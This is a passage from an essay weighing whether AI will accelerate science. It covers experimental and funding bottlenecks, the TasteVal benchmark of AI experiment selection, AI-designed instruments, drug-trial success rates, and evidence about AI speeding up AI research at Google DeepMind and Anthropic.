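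The Google DeepMind essay makes a similar argument about experiments. AI agents have made ideas easy to generate, but testing them remains "physical and institutional", and in most fields the gap between the two is widening. The company and others are building automated laboratories, but these are expensive and at an early stage, and robots can't make cells divide or chemicals react faster. This argument is more credible coming from a company that sells AI, although the essay also asks governments to pay for access to AI agents and for more laboratories.

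Funding also takes time. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, puts the wait for a grant at 12 to 18 months. Suppose a laboratory waits 15 months for a grant and then works for three years. If AI makes the work five times as fast, the total falls from 51 months to about 22, so the whole project is only 2.3 times as fast. Laboratories can reduce the delay by applying for the next grant while the current one is running, but someone with a new idea and no money has to wait.

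Some of these limits are easier to change than others. A funder could decide to answer in a month, and AI could help it check applications. Biological limits seem harder to change, but scientists have sometimes got round them with a new method. Tuberculosis bacteria grow as slowly as they did for Koch, but since about 2010 doctors have been able to detect them in about two hours with a machine that copies their DNA. Cryo-electron microscopy likewise let researchers work out protein structures without waiting for crystals to grow.

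Amodei's answer to the sceptics relies on this difference. He agrees that experiments on cells and animals will at first slow even very capable AI, but he expects AI to find ways around many of the delays over time, for example by learning from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals. He expects some delay to remain, because researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce. If he is right, the time between a hypothesis and a confirmed result should shrink in laboratory biology, including in laboratories with ordinary budgets. If untested ideas accumulate while the number of confirmed ones stays the same, that would be evidence against his view.

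### Could AI choose better experiments?

One remedy for slow experiments is to need fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments in AI research, using eight open-ended problems on subjects such as selecting training data for a language model. The system being tested describes each experiment in words. A second AI program, the same one for every participant, writes the code, runs it on a single powerful chip and reports the result. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time.

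Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave them the same conditions. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard for calculating

efficiency = (chip time the expert needed to reach a score) / (chip time the AI needed to reach it)

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

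This matters because it affects the part of the work that the argument from breadth leaves untouched. Suppose the remaining 20 percent of a project consists entirely of experiments, and better choices mean that it needs 2.3 times fewer. The speed-up is then

1 / (0.2 / 2.3) = 11.5

instead of 5.

This result is hard to apply to laboratory work. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that a computer could score reliably, usually in under ten minutes, while a biologist may wait six weeks for a result and then be unable to tell what it means. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score from an older model, Opus 5.0, on four of the problems, its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison was harsh on the model because the experts had been able to see their scores.

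The AI systems also had weaknesses that would be expensive in biology. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Claude model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to luck. None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the published literature, but neither did any of the experts' solutions. The AI systems and experts were all working on a problem that someone else had chosen, so the test doesn't show whether AI can find problems worth solving.

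There are a few encouraging cases from biology. Gary Peltz of Stanford picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This is a very small sample. If two of the five drugs work, both would be among Co-Scientist's three by chance 30% of the time.

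A fair test would be easy to design but slow to run. Laboratories could let AI choose the experiments for a random half of their projects and scientists choose them for the rest, with equal budgets. They would then count the experiments needed for each finding that another laboratory confirms. An advantage close to 2.3 in biology would be strong evidence that AI differs from earlier instruments, none of which could decide what to measure next. No advantage would suggest that the result depends on quick and reliable scores.

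### AI as a maker of instruments

AI might also speed up science by producing new instruments, as significant as the microscope or sequencer. If Krauss is right that major discoveries depend on new tools, this could matter more than faster analysis of existing data. Evans drew that lesson in the August 2026 *Nature* review of his book, *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools*. Krauss quotes its advice that "to think differently, we must first build the tools to see differently".

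AI already designs some instruments. *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* (Leong, 2026) reports that AI has produced layouts for physics experiments that outperform human designs. In 2025, Mario Krenn and two colleagues published dozens of designs for gravitational-wave detectors that a computer search had found. In simulations, many were more sensitive than a leading human design for a future version of LIGO. But somebody would still have to build the detector. LIGO took 21 years from the start of work on its site to its first detection, so a better design would save only a small part of the wait.

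Software instruments avoid most of this delay. According to the Google DeepMind essay, many scientists who lack the skills to write the programs they need can now get a usable one in minutes by describing it. The company's AlphaEvolve system, which generates many versions of a program and refines those that score best, has already improved the analysis of genetic data. AI is therefore likely to help much sooner in fields that need a new program than in fields that need a new machine.

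In the boldest version of the argument, Amodei estimates that biologists discover about one major, broadly useful tool or technique a year, such as CRISPR gene editing, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks powerful AI could make them at least ten times as common, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He argues that talent limits the rate of these discoveries, for three reasons: the same few people often make several, many could have come years earlier, and the successful projects were often small and neglected.

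How much a tenfold increase would achieve depends on how the discoveries combine with other work. If half of progress comes from them and the two halves simply add up, the total rises to

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times

its old rate. But if each discovery takes only half of the time needed for an advance, and the other half goes into follow-up work that is no faster than before, Amdahl's law gives

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 10) ≈ 1.8

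Amodei expects the follow-up work to speed up too, because he thinks most other progress follows from the new tools. Progress in ancient DNA research did follow from sequencing, but progress on new drugs largely did not.

Amodei's reasons also have other explanations. People who make one great discovery get money and good students, which helps them make another. His main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, which biologists had known of since the 1980s but took another 25 years to use for editing genes. But the Japanese researchers who noticed the repeated sequences in 1987 didn't know what they were for. In 2005, biologists compared them with virus DNA that others had sequenced and worked out that bacteria might use them against viruses. An experiment confirmed this in 2007, and the editing tool followed in 2012. Much of the delay was therefore spent waiting for data that cleverer people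 could not have deduced. Koch's method of growing bacteria on jelly fits Amodei's account better, since it needed no new ingredients.

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei published by Asimov Press, Niko McCarty accepts that AI will speed up biology but argues that experiments must first become easier and faster, and that methods must improve. McCarty thinks this will take both machine learning and new laboratory techniques. The two views are closer than they look, because Amodei wants AI to invent those techniques.

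To find out who is right, someone would have to list AI-designed instruments when they first appear, including those that later fail, and follow them for perhaps ten years. Amodei's claim would gain support if many laboratories adopted the instruments and used them to make findings that had been impossible before. The claim would be much weaker if most of the designs were still simulations by then.

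### Could AI predict which drugs will work?

AI might also help drug companies choose better candidates by making their tests better at predicting results in patients. David Shaywitz, a physician who writes about the drug industry, discusses this in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). Shaywitz, Andreas Bender, Jack Scannell and others modelled equal improvements in the speed, cost and success rate of each stage of drug development. Higher success rates in clinical trials, especially phase II, had the largest effect.

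BIO's average success rates help explain why. Only 29 percent of drugs that enter phase II get through it. If all of them did, the same number of first trials would lead to 3.4 times as many approvals (1 / 0.29). The same calculation gives 1.9 times as many for phase I and 1.7 times as many for phase III.

Yet most AI work in the industry is on a much earlier step, finding molecules that bind to a target. Shaywitz thinks this is because AI does best with plenty of relevant data, a clear goal and quick, reliable feedback. AlphaFold had all three, but predicting what a drug will do in a patient has less of each, because results in one kind of cell at one dose may be a poor guide to its effect in a person, and two laboratories can get different results from what looks like the same experiment.

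Some companies have tried to predict trial results directly. Insilico Medicine reported in 2023 that its program inClinico had correctly forecast 79 percent of a set of phase II trials that had since finished. That is less impressive than it sounds, since predicting failure for every phase II drug in BIO's figures would be right 71 percent of the time. Such a program could still save money by helping a company drop a bad drug early, but the company would have to find a drug that works by other means.

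Scannell points out that if AI clearly improves the overall productivity of drug research, it will have done something that genomics, high-speed testing and other extraordinarily important innovations did not. AI could still do this, because it might improve the prediction of results in patients, which those innovations mostly didn't. But the burden of proof is on those who expect a change.

Amodei offers a reason why trials might also get shorter. He thinks much of their slowness comes from having to measure drugs that barely work. The number of patients needed in each half of a trial is roughly

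n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who fall ill with and without the drug. (The 7.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference by the usual standard.) In the PCSK9 trial the shares were 9.8 and 11.3 percent, which requires about 6,600 patients in each half. A drug that halved the risk would need fewer than 400. With the original number of patients, such a trial could end much earlier, provided the benefit appeared quickly. The arithmetic supports Amodei, but it only helps once somebody has found a much better drug. Regulators would also still want enough patients to reveal rare side effects.

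The clearest evidence would come from comparing the phase II success rate of drugs that companies chose with AI to that of other drugs aimed at similarly well-understood targets. So far, four out of ten AI-chosen drugs have succeeded. If their true success rate is 40 percent rather than 29 percent, a trial record of about 140 drugs would have a good chance of showing the difference, and phase II takes more than three years.

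### Does AI speed up AI research?

The evidence that AI speeds up research is mixed even in AI research, which should be one of the easiest fields to speed up because its experiments run on computers and its researchers write code all day. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research at Google DeepMind, though it also found that AI was taking over some parts of the work while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

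The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), Kavukcuoglu did not say that the process runs without people.

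The two statements may not conflict. A company can release models more often without making faster progress. AI could also be helping a great deal to keep progress steady while the remaining problems get harder, as better tools have done for computer chips. But the October report deserves more weight on the question of pace, because it used measurements and Kavukcuoglu was also promoting new products.

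METR reached a different result for Anthropic. It found that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks AI's contribution probably accounts for most of the speedup.

A doubling would be a large effect for any research tool, though well short of the fivefold gain in the example. Companies have also been buying more chips, which would speed up progress even if AI did none of the research. The most useful measure would therefore be how much models improve for a given amount of computing power and number of researchers. If that rises well above its earlier trend at several companies, AI is speeding up at least one science in a way that sequencing never did for medicine.
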